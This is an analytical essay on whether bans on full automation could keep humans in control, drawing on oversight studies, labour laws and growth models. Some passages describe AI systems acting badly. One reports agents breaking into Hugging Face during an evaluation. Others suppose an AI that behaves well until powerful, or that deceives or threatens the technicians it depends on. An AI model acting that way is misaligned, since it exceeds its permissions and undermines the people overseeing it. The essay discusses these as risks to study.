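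Lobel gives the example of aircraft, which may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She also agrees with the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, partly because a human override could make the trucks less safe. She cites an official estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but the estimate does not measure how many of those crashes software would avoid or how many new ones it would cause.

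Medicine provides stronger support. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so physicians gained very little from access to a model that outperformed them. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a similar result for court cases. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's predictions made better predictions than those who did not, but still did much worse than the algorithm. The review also cites several studies in which people frequently overrode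 AI recommendations, so deference to AI is not the only problem.

Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough estimate of when the person lowers accuracy. If the chatbot is right on a share p of questions, people with access to it score about 0.71p + 0.31(1 − p), or 0.31 + 0.40p. The chatbot alone scores p. These scores are equal when p is about 0.52, so on questions like these, a chatbot that is right more than 52% of the time would do better without the person. The calculation assumes that people would defer equally often to a very accurate chatbot and a poor one, which is unlikely.

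Lobel's argument is about the average performance of systems that are trying to do the job they were built for. Someone who wants a ban to keep AI under control could accept a lower average in return for protection against a rare disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. A system that behaved well until it had enough power to behave badly would pass every comparison Lobel proposes, and a rule against human intervention would then remove the people who might have stopped it. Her aviation example doesn't involve removing people, since the pilots are still on board.

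Still, a human reviewer who rarely catches errors costs money and may reduce accuracy while giving everyone else false confidence. Htin warns that the reviewer can also become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. If the required human takes most of the blame, the company has less reason to make the system safe.

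### When review works

The best reply to Lobel is that review can work when the reviewer has enough time, evidence from outside the system under review, and real power to refuse.

In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower review would have caught more. Motivation and feedback probably help too. Shaw and Nave's participants were much more likely to reject wrong advice when they had an incentive to be accurate and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The programmers caught 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

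Training alone seems insufficient. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed AI recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

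That is a useful gain, but the second opinion came from machines, so it would protect against a fault in one model much more than against a fault that all the models shared. An explanation from the system under review is even weaker evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. Htin suggests making judges write down their own reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score, and California's SB 947 would require a reviewer to find corroborating evidence. But Htin also recognises that a hospital may buy a system because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, and then the doctor has no way to verify what it finds.

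The power to veto an AI system's work is useful only if the reviewer has time to use it and isn't penalized for doing so. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need (2026)*, an experiment with 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, counted it as a success when the person in charge found a design flaw and refused to approve the work. An employer who measured only output would count the same refusal as a loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. That awareness is not much use to a reviewer who has 30 seconds per case and a quota to meet.

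Several versions of a ban would not meet these conditions. If a hospital kept only one radiologist to sign its reports, she would have a legal veto but hardly any time to read the scans. A staffing mandate could give radiologists enough time, but it would not require them to use it to read the scans.

### AI that needs people to keep it running

An AI system that aimed to keep operating, and needed people to do so, would have a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, whatever its other goals. AI systems currently depend on people to build power stations, make chips and replace failed equipment in data centres. Anthropic's estimate that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks suggests that this dependence will last for some time even without a ban. A ban would matter later, if robots became cheap enough to do the work.

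A law can stop companies from using robots in a power station without making AI dependent on people. If capable robots exist, an AI system that is willing to break the law could use them. Only a shortage of such robots would make it dependent on people, so the law would have to limit how many people build, as well as the jobs the robots do. A ban on deployment might indirectly reduce the number built, because manufacturers build fewer machines when customers can't use them.

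Even if an AI system really depended on human workers, this would protect people less than it seems to. Dependence restrains only a system that plans ahead and tries to preserve itself, not one that causes a disaster by mistake or follows a criminal's orders. A system may also need people's work without needing them to be free, and it could pay, deceive or threaten a few thousand technicians while neglecting everyone else. Or it might behave well only until robots could take over the repairs. Its good behaviour until then would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards, though the delay would give researchers more time to find out what its goals were.

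### A smaller market for AI that replaces everyone

Developers spend heavily on general AI partly because they hope to sell it as a substitute for labour. A ban could reduce the profit they expect from this and shift investment towards tools that need a skilled user.

How much a ban weakened the incentive to develop AI that can replace workers would depend on its design. Suppose a hospital's twelve radiologists earn equal salaries, and a developer offers software that could replace all of them. If the law requires one radiologist to stay and sign the reports, the hospital can still save eleven salaries, so the developer can still offer eleven-twelfths of the original savings. If a staffing mandate keeps all twelve in their jobs, the hospital saves no salaries and will pay only for greater speed or accuracy. The staffing mandate weakens the developer's incentive much more, but it also gives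 up much more of the benefit of automation.

Even a strict law would leave other reasons to build general AI. A model that helps workers in a hundred occupations may need nearly the same abilities as one that could replace them. Armies and foreign firms might buy systems that domestic employers could not legally use. AI companies also want systems that can do AI research, because these could help them build better models sooner.

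### Inside the laboratories

The unauthorised agent actions that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training and testing, before the systems had replaced any workers. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. A law forbidding employers to dismiss all their staff would not have applied, because OpenAI was only testing the agents.

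AI already does a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised this work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to the news site Help Net Security.

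Most versions of a ban would allow the share of AI research done by AI to rise almost to 100%. A ban on fully automated firms would permit a laboratory in which AI did all the research, as long as the company kept some human staff, and a ban on automating the whole economy would not affect such a laboratory. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to name AI research as a reserved task or a protected occupation, or limit the capabilities of the systems that laboratories may build.

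Reserving all AI research for people would be difficult, because programmers in many other industries do similar work with similar tools. A narrower law could require people to decide when to start a large training run, whether to give a model access to the internet, and whether to change the software that monitors it. A laboratory makes few enough of these decisions that its staff could spend days on each one. But they would still have to judge code and test results produced largely by AI, and the programmers in the coding study missed most of the defects in code that had passed its checks.

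## What have existing bans and staffing rules done?

Existing limits on automation nearly always cover only one industry or kind of decision, but they give some evidence of whether a ban can keep people in work, how long it lasts and what it costs.

### Rules about dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but it does not limit the automation of work itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result, and may not use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing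 that this happened. The penalty is $500 per violation.

SB 947 restricts how employers fire people but does not stop them from replacing workers with software. A hospital manager could still dismiss all twelve radiologists and let software read the scans, as long as she made the decision herself. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, instead pointed to "bossware", software for managing staff, which has led to people losing their jobs by mistake.

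Even as a human-in-the-loop rule, the act is weaker than some accounts suggest. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) states that reviewers must bring their own evidence, and Khan described the bill in similar terms. But the final text lets reviewers corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. If a productivity score is wrong because the software missed half of someone's work, a reviewer who looks only at the software's records may confirm the mistake. The act also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so employers may claim that the score was only one factor. However, once somebody shows that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove that it complied with the act or did not primarily rely on the system.

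Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in October 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, protected independent contractors as well as employees, and usually required employers to give notice before using a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) quotes Newsom's objection that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

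California's governor signed a different notice requirement, SB 951, along with SB 947. From 1 January 2027, it will require employers to disclose when automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff. They must identify the jobs and locations affected, the functions they are automating and the type of technology. The layoffs remain legal, but the state will publish summaries of the disclosures, which could show how often Californian firms replace people outright. Surveys of AI use do not measure this. The summaries will not cover firms that automate gradually by not replacing staff who leave.

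A Chinese court has gone further by making replacement more expensive. Zhou, a quality-assurance worker at a technology firm in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan ($3,655) a month checking AI-generated sentences, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026). When language models took over his job, the firm offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the firm dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou sought more money through arbitration and won. The firm sued and lost, first in the district court and then on appeal.

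The central question was whether AI had caused a "major change" in circumstances that made it impossible to continue the contract, and the courts decided that it had not. The firm had chosen to save money with AI, which is different from closing down or running into operating difficulties, and the alternative job it offered paid unreasonably little. In a separate statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the appeal court said that companies cannot unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress.

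Zhou asked for compensation and the courts ordered the firm to pay it, which is less than a ban on replacing workers with AI. Nothing in the reported reasoning would stop a firm from automating a job if it offered the worker a comparable position, agreed a settlement or waited for him to retire. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that legal scholars welcomed the ruling as a reassuring signal while China's leaders push industries to adopt AI widely.

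### Work reserved for lawyers and clinicians

Another Californian law, SB 574, regulates the work itself. From 1 January 2027 a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes this as a ban on handing over core legal work such as drafting briefs. But the statute lists no core tasks and defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law", according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026). Mondaq interprets the law as still allowing AI to research, draft and review documents if a lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. A firm with highly automated workflows could stay in business, but it would take a risk if its lawyers merely approved whatever the software produced.

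Two other provisions are much more definite, and each reserves a task for humans. The lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, whether it came from AI, a paralegal or an old brief. Arbitrators may not delegate their decisions to generative AI (Benesch, *California's New AI Law*, 2026).

Legislators passed SB 574 because lawyers had been filing documents that contained material invented by AI. Benesch reports that a committee cited a California lawyer's brief, drafted with ChatGPT, in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented, and a researcher's catalogue of 1,641 legal decisions involving such errors. The Assembly vote was 75–0. This reason for the law will become weaker if AI stops inventing citations. Someone who wanted to keep people in charge of the courts would then see a stronger reason for the law, because lawyers are more likely to stop paying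 attention to a system that rarely makes mistakes.

AB 1979, which Newsom signed at the same time, bars hospitals and clinics from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law requires a licensed person to perform, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979*. If the law requires a licensed doctor to interpret a scan, a hospital can't leave that to software, however accurate. But AB 1979 relies on existing licensing rules to determine which tasks need a person, so it doesn't protect anyone whose work needs no licence.

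These Californian laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects on jobs, prices or accuracy.

### The dockworkers' contract

The most explicit ban on full automation is in a union contract. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States. Its *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, lasts until 30 September 2030. The contract forbids developing fully automated terminals and using fully automated equipment to handle containers. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction".

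On its own, this clause might prohibit very little. A terminal where one supervisor watched a hundred machines and could stop any of them would arguably still involve human interaction. Other clauses are stricter. No port may use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore. Employers may operate new yard cranes remotely, but an ILA member must control the vertical and horizontal movement of the cargo. A terminal must also have at least one operator per machine when it serves ships and trucks at the same time. When it serves only ships, local negotiators decide the number.

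The contract combines a ban on full automation with tasks reserved for people and a staffing mandate. The staffing mandate prevents an employer from having one person supervise a whole yard of cranes.

Employers have to give notice before they buy new technology. The union and employer then have 120 days to agree on staffing locally. If they can't, the dispute goes to a joint committee, and if that fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. Employers can skip this process for minor technology that doesn't affect staffing or job functions if the committee's two chairs agree. The union can request an audit by an outside firm that both sides choose. A terminal operator found in violation pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work. These penalties are much heavier than those in SB 947.

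The union obtained these terms after a three-day strike in October 2024. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which also raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025). The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract also prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment.

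Dockworkers can win a ban because they can close ports. This supports the argument that people have power when others need their work, but it also limits what we can infer from their contract about other workers. A few thousand illustrators would not halt an economy by refusing to work, so employers would have little reason to promise them anything.

The same contract also contains an older response to automation, paying workers for the jobs they lose. Shipping containers removed much of the work of loading cargo by hand. Employers still pay royalties introduced in 1960, 1971 and 1977, each generally $1 per ton of containerised cargo that ILA members do not pack or unpack. Two of the royalties supplement dockworkers' pay, and the other helps fund their healthcare. This resembles Korinek and Juelfs's proposal to share the returns from machines, but within one industry. The dockworkers accepted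 the money but kept demanding limits on automation, perhaps because they doubted that employers would keep paying a workforce they no longer needed.

The ban's effect on prices and productivity is hard to isolate. The employers agreed to the wage increase and the automation terms together, and ports on both coasts are under the same contract, so there is no otherwise similar port without the ban for comparison.

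### Two people on a train

American freight trains usually have a crew of two: an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. The rule exempted some operations and let railways apply to run others with one person.

The campaign for two-person train crews gained strength after an oil train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it for the night. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. When the American regulator first proposed a two-person rule in 2016, officially for safety, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were safer or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly because a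 staffing rule might impede automation, and revived it under the next administration.

An earlier rail dispute shows what can happen to a staffing mandate when the work disappears. Firemen tended the boilers of steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no boiler fire, but a 1937 agreement kept firemen on most of them. The unions argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer, while the railways complained that they were paying people to do nothing. In 1963 Congress forced the two sides into arbitration, and the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The firemen belonged to one of the country's most strongly organised workforces, and trains could not legally run without many of their colleagues, but this did not save jobs that the railways could show they no longer needed.

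### Oregon's petrol pumps

Economists have better measurements of a much more modest rule, the ban on self-service petrol. New Jersey adopted one in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, so that only attendants could fill a car. Oregon legislators cited safety, the needs of elderly and disabled drivers, and employment, according to East Oregonian's *Q&A* (2023). In New Jersey, larger stations petitioned for the ban to avoid competition, though they talked about safety and jobs, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The odd staying power of NJ filling station attendants* (2026). A law that protects workers can also protect established firms from cheaper rivals, and those firms may lobby for it.

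At the start of 2018, Oregon allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, used this partial repeal to estimate what the ban had cost. His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the price change in counties that kept the ban from the change in counties that dropped it:

effect = (price after − price before, repeal counties) − (price after − price before, other counties)

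The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in the price of crude oil. It gives the right answer only if prices in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the repeal. Melo found that repeal reduced prices by 4.4 cents per gallon. That would save a household with three licensed drivers about $90 a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the saving would probably be larger in Oregon's cities and in New Jersey, where labour costs more. This extrapolates from rural counties, but the reasoning is plausible.

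In East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023), a spokesperson for the motoring organisation AAA disagreed, saying research showed that the ban was not a significant factor in petrol prices. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as significant. GAO's *Motor Fuels*, an older report from the US Government Accountability Office, listed the ban alongside high transport costs and above-average state taxes as influences on Oregon's prices. With these other influences present, an effect of a few cents is easy to miss in a comparison of average prices between states, and Melo's method is better suited to finding it.

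Estimates of the jobs at stake are rougher. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis's *Self service gas and taxes* (2012) calculated that if Oregon had as many petrol station workers per person as neighbouring Washington, it would have 7,403 instead of 9,810. The difference is 2,407 jobs, or about a quarter of the total. Other differences between the two states may account for part of that gap. The estimate also doesn't show that 2,407 people would have been unemployed without the ban, because many would have found other work.

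Oregon ended its ban on self-service petrol in the rest of the state in 2023, after 72 years, which left New Jersey as the only state with one, according to Fortune (2023). Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars* reports that owners may convert only half of their pumps to self-service, and that self-service petrol can't be cheaper than petrol pumped by an attendant. Dacia Grayber, who chaired the committee that heard the bill, said, "We're not in the business of jobs destruction." The equal-price rule protects disabled customers from paying extra for help, but it also removes the discount that would have persuaded other customers to pump their own.

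This case is an imperfect precedent because customers replaced the attendants and no machine took over all the work. Still, it shows that a staffing mandate can last for decades when it costs each customer very little and the workers and firms that benefit are willing to defend it. The cost of a general ban would be much harder to ignore, especially if machines became far better than people at producing most things.

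### Plans that went nowhere, and an old ban that failed

Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, came closer to proposing general control over automation. In September 2019, while seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, he called in a *Wired* opinion piece for a Federal Automation and Worker Protection Agency. A company would have needed the agency's permission for automation that displaced workers. It would also have had to offer those workers either severance or new jobs at equal pay, and to pay five years' worth of payroll taxes on each job it eliminated. De Blasio withdrew from the race later that month, and Congress did not take up the idea. His plan would have taxed and slowed full automation without forbidding it, and his stated concern was job losses.

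India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that the government would not allow driverless cars. He argued that they would take work from drivers in a country that badly needed jobs. No statute specifically banning driverless cars seems to have followed. A ban is relatively easy to promise when hardly anyone is ready to sell the technology. That promise would be tested when driverless taxis became cheap and safe enough for Indian passengers to want them.

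An English ban on a cloth-finishing machine failed to protect the workers who relied on it. In 1552 Parliament banned gig mills, which raised the surface fibres of woollen cloth, a job that workers otherwise did by hand with prickly teasel heads. The stated reason was that the mills damaged the cloth. Some clothiers in the west of England used gig mills anyway, claiming that their machines differed from the ones Parliament had meant. Around 1800, as gig mills and mechanical shears spread, workers raised money for lawyers and petitioned Parliament to enforce the ban. Parliament suspended it from 1803 and repealed it in 1809. Three years later, cloth finishers in Yorkshire joined the Luddites, bands of workers who smashed machines.

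The ban had been law for 257 years, but that is weak evidence of its strength, because employers tolerated it while they could ignore it. Parliament repealed it soon after workers tried to use it against machines that threatened their living. Supporters of a modern ban hope that repeal would at least be public and give people time to resist. The cloth workers had several years' warning and organised well, but most of them could not vote, and they failed to stop the repeal.

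### From one industry to the whole economy

All of these rules are partial, so adding up their results would not give the effect of a general ban. Oregon's rule required attendants only at petrol stations, so the rest of the state's economy could automate freely, and the gains helped to pay for the attendants. A general ban would leave fewer unrestricted industries to produce those gains. The benefit could also be larger than these cases suggest, because a pump attendant who lost her job could look for another, but after full automation of the whole economy there might be no other job to find.

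Almost nobody adopted these rules because of AI risk. McNerney came closest when he said of SB 947 that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", but his law concerns unfair dismissal. As a result, researchers have studied prices and job numbers, but not whether the protected workers kept any influence over their employers or their government. The cases give some indirect evidence on this. Oregon's attendants kept their jobs for decades without gaining any obvious power over the oil industry. Dockworkers have a great deal of power over shipping, but they had it before they negotiated the ban, which helps them keep it. This suggests that a law could more easily preserve people's existing leverage than create leverage for people who have none.

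## What would the economy lose?

Twelve radiologists who spend two minutes on each report can sign 2,880 reports in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can sign only 576. Software could read a million scans overnight, but a hospital that is not allowed to act on unsigned reports could still use only 576 of them a day. Economists call such work a bottleneck, and in some of their models a few bottlenecks limit growth no matter how much other work machines do. These models are the main evidence on what a general ban would cost, because no country seems to have tried one.

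### The arithmetic of reserved tasks

The elasticity of substitution can also describe how easily an economy makes up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. At 0, doing more of other tasks doesn't help at all, just as extra engines can't replace a car's missing wheels.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, because total output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task (one divided by the average of their reciprocals). Suppose the law reserves 10% of all tasks for people and machines take over the rest. Let r be the amount of each reserved task and m the amount of each automated task, both equal to 1 at the start. Output is then

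Y = 1 / (0.1/r + 0.9/m)

which also starts at 1. As machines do more and more, 0.9/m shrinks towards zero and Y approaches r/0.1. If the reserved tasks keep the same number of staff, r stays at 1 and output can never exceed 10 times its starting level. If all the displaced workers move into the reserved tasks, r rises to 10 and the ceiling rises to 100. Reserving only 1% of tasks gives ceilings of 100 and 10,000.

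For any reserved share q and any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is q^(−σ/(1−σ)) with fixed staffing and q^(−1/(1−σ)) if everyone moves. The results are very sensitive to σ:

| Elasticity | 10% reserved, staffing fixed | 10% reserved, all workers move | 1% reserved, staffing fixed | 1% reserved, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 10 billion |
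| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The right elasticity would depend on which tasks the law reserved. If a hospital may not treat anyone without a signed report, more scanning can't make up for fewer signatures, and the elasticity is close to 0. If the law reserved stage acting, audiences who found human actors too expensive could watch something else, so a shortage of actors would hold back the economy much less.

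A ceiling of ten times current output would hardly matter to an economy growing at 2% a year, which would take 116 years to reach it. But Korinek and Juelfs note that growth might increase by orders of magnitude if machines replaced labour. At 30% a year, output would grow tenfold in less than nine years. A ban would also start to slow growth well before output reached the ceiling. With fixed staffing and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling everything machines do would multiply output by 1.8, about 9% less than if machines did all the tasks. The shortfall would be 47% after a tenfold increase and 91% after a hundredfold increase.

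A ban would still allow AI to help people do more work. If AI let each person do five times as much of a reserved task, the ceiling on output would be five times higher. But the easiest way for a radiologist to sign more reports is to spend less time checking each one, so a law meant to guarantee careful review would have to leave some of the bottleneck in place.

The elasticity also determines who would receive the income. At a low elasticity, a ban would give most of the income to the people doing the reserved tasks, and this is also when it would cost everyone else the most. Suppose employers pay people the value of what they add, and machines do a hundred times as much as at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed staffing, the people doing the reserved 10% of tasks would receive 92% of all income, while nine out of ten workers would have no job. With an elasticity of 2, the people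 doing the reserved tasks would receive only about 1% of income.

### Work that growth can't do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen in the long run without a ban. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that general AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount X of any task is then

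X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into the task, Q is the computing power, and α is the computing power needed to match one person.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more bottleneck work, or the value of that work rises without limit. His possible examples are producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure, science, decision making, logistics, policing and national security. Output can grow indefinitely while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, and without the price of that work rising excessively. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges as examples of this kind.

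He finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because otherwise human labour would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Output then grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

That fall could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have roughly 100,000 to 10 million times the computing power of today's computers. By his figures, the world's computing power has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take another 30 to 40 years to match the brains. The estimate assumes that AI needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same work. If it needs much less, labour's share could fall far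 sooner.

Restrepo doesn't model a ban, but his equations can represent a reserved task by setting its α to infinity. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes nearly the same change, but because it assumes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks. Human labour then persists even with unlimited computing power. A law could have the same effect as long as people obeyed it.

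Reserving supplementary work, such as judging or customer support, for humans would reduce growth little in the long run. But people who want a ban because of AI risk care most about who controls the army, the power supply and AI research, and nearly all of this is on Restrepo's list of likely bottlenecks. Their best option is probably to reserve very small parts of it. At an elasticity of 0.5, a law that reserved one task in 10,000 would cap output at 10,000 times its current level, even with fixed staffing. Decisions to launch a weapon or start a large training run could plausibly fit within that share of tasks, but all military work or all research could not.

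*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion that the economy would lose little without human workers. In its model, the cost of having people verify AI's work limits growth, because unverified AI produces things that look useful but damage the economy. If the model is right, a rule requiring verification might raise output, at least where firms would otherwise skip verification to save money. But this requires that people can verify the work, and the experiments on human oversight give some reason to doubt that they can.

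### Barnett's growth argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the pro-automation company Mechanize, claims that halting AI that replaces labour would halt most economic growth.

Restrepo's equations support a version of this. In the standard theory he starts from, technological progress depends on population growth, because research needs human brains and ideas get harder to find. If the population stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero. General AI would let research expand with computing power instead. Output would then grow at the rate

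g_Y = g_Q (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grew by 10% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 15% a year. Restrepo does not predict an explosion, since that would require computing power itself to explode.

But this compares an economy in which machines can do everything with one in which they can't replace researchers at all. Most bans on full automation would let machines replace many people, and growth could continue for a long time under many of these bans. Barnett's argument is much stronger against a law that stopped firms from replacing anyone, or that reserved all scientific work for humans. A slowdown in science would also delay medical treatments, a loss that measures of output capture poorly.

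Growth without a ban might also be slower than Barnett expects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that AI research could run into its own bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. If such shortages held back growth anyway, a ban would prevent less of it.

### Being needed and being paid

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much after artificial general intelligence (AGI) as before. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to a "no-AGI zone", where they would produce everything in the old way and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can increase total output, so these workers must already add at least as much as their old wages where they are. If he is right, a ban that kept the whole economy working in the old way would reduce total wages as well as profits.

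Individual workers could still lose heavily. Restrepo finds that if software limits automation, workers' wages drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that only those workers could do. People whose work machines still can't do may meanwhile earn large premiums.

Korinek and Juelfs are much more worried about wages. Suppose a machine that can replace any worker costs $1 billion, a person can survive on $1,000, and the machine's price halves every two years. In about 40 years the machine would be cheaper than keeping the person alive, and hardly anyone could live on a competitive wage.

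Much of the disagreement is about resources other than labour and computing power. People in Restrepo's zone would need land and energy, and his guarantee would fail if demand from machines raised their prices. He replies that the combined total of wages and returns on land would still rise, and that people own the land as they own their labour. But they don't own it equally. Korinek and Juelfs report that 47% of American families have no investments in the stock market and that the median family's wealth would cover only about two years of income.

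A ban would not necessarily solve this problem, because necessary work can be badly paid. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to press the machines' "on-switch" every morning but has almost no use for anyone else. That job is essential, but competition for it could push the wage below the cost of living. The same could happen if a law reserved the signing of radiology reports for humans and 10,000 qualified people applied for twelve posts. The signers would need a union, a minimum wage or a limit on licences to keep their wages from falling that far.

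### Firms that automate too much

There is also an economic argument for slowing automation that is unrelated to AI risk. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group, because the workers they lay off are also customers.

Suppose seven identical firms each employ 100 people at $100 a day. AI can do each job for $30 a day, so replacing a worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of her pay through a new job or benefits and loses the other $70. She would have spent half of that on the seven firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $35. The firms share this loss equally, so the one that dismissed her loses only $5 of sales and its rivals lose the other $30. These proportions are an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, not estimates from data.

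Jobs also get steadily harder to automate. In this example it costs $35 a day to fit AI into the 35th job and $65 to fit it into the 65th. A firm deciding alone gains $65 from each replacement, the $70 saving less its $5 of lost sales, so it automates 65 jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop at 35 jobs. In general, the share of jobs that firms automate is

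- (s − ℓ/N)/k if each firm decides alone
- (s − ℓ)/k if they decide together

where s is the saving per job, ℓ is the spending lost, N is the number of firms and k measures how fast the difficulty rises. Both shares have to lie between 0 and 1.

Even firms that understand the problem automate too much, since each does best by automating 65 jobs whatever the others do. An agreement to hold back would not last, because every firm would gain by breaking it. In the model, better AI makes the excess automation worse. Each firm hopes to produce more and take customers from the others, but when all of them do this, none gains customers.

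One objection is that displaced workers find new jobs. In an essay described by Fortune (2026), the venture-capital firm a16z argues that fears of mass displacement rest on the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work. History gives this some support. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding that 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, excess automation would vanish if displaced workers recovered all their pay, and firms would automate too little if those workers moved to better-paid jobs. But displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past. Korinek and Juelfs also distinguish their concern from the fallacy, since they accept that there might be plenty of new jobs but worry that these would not pay enough to live on.

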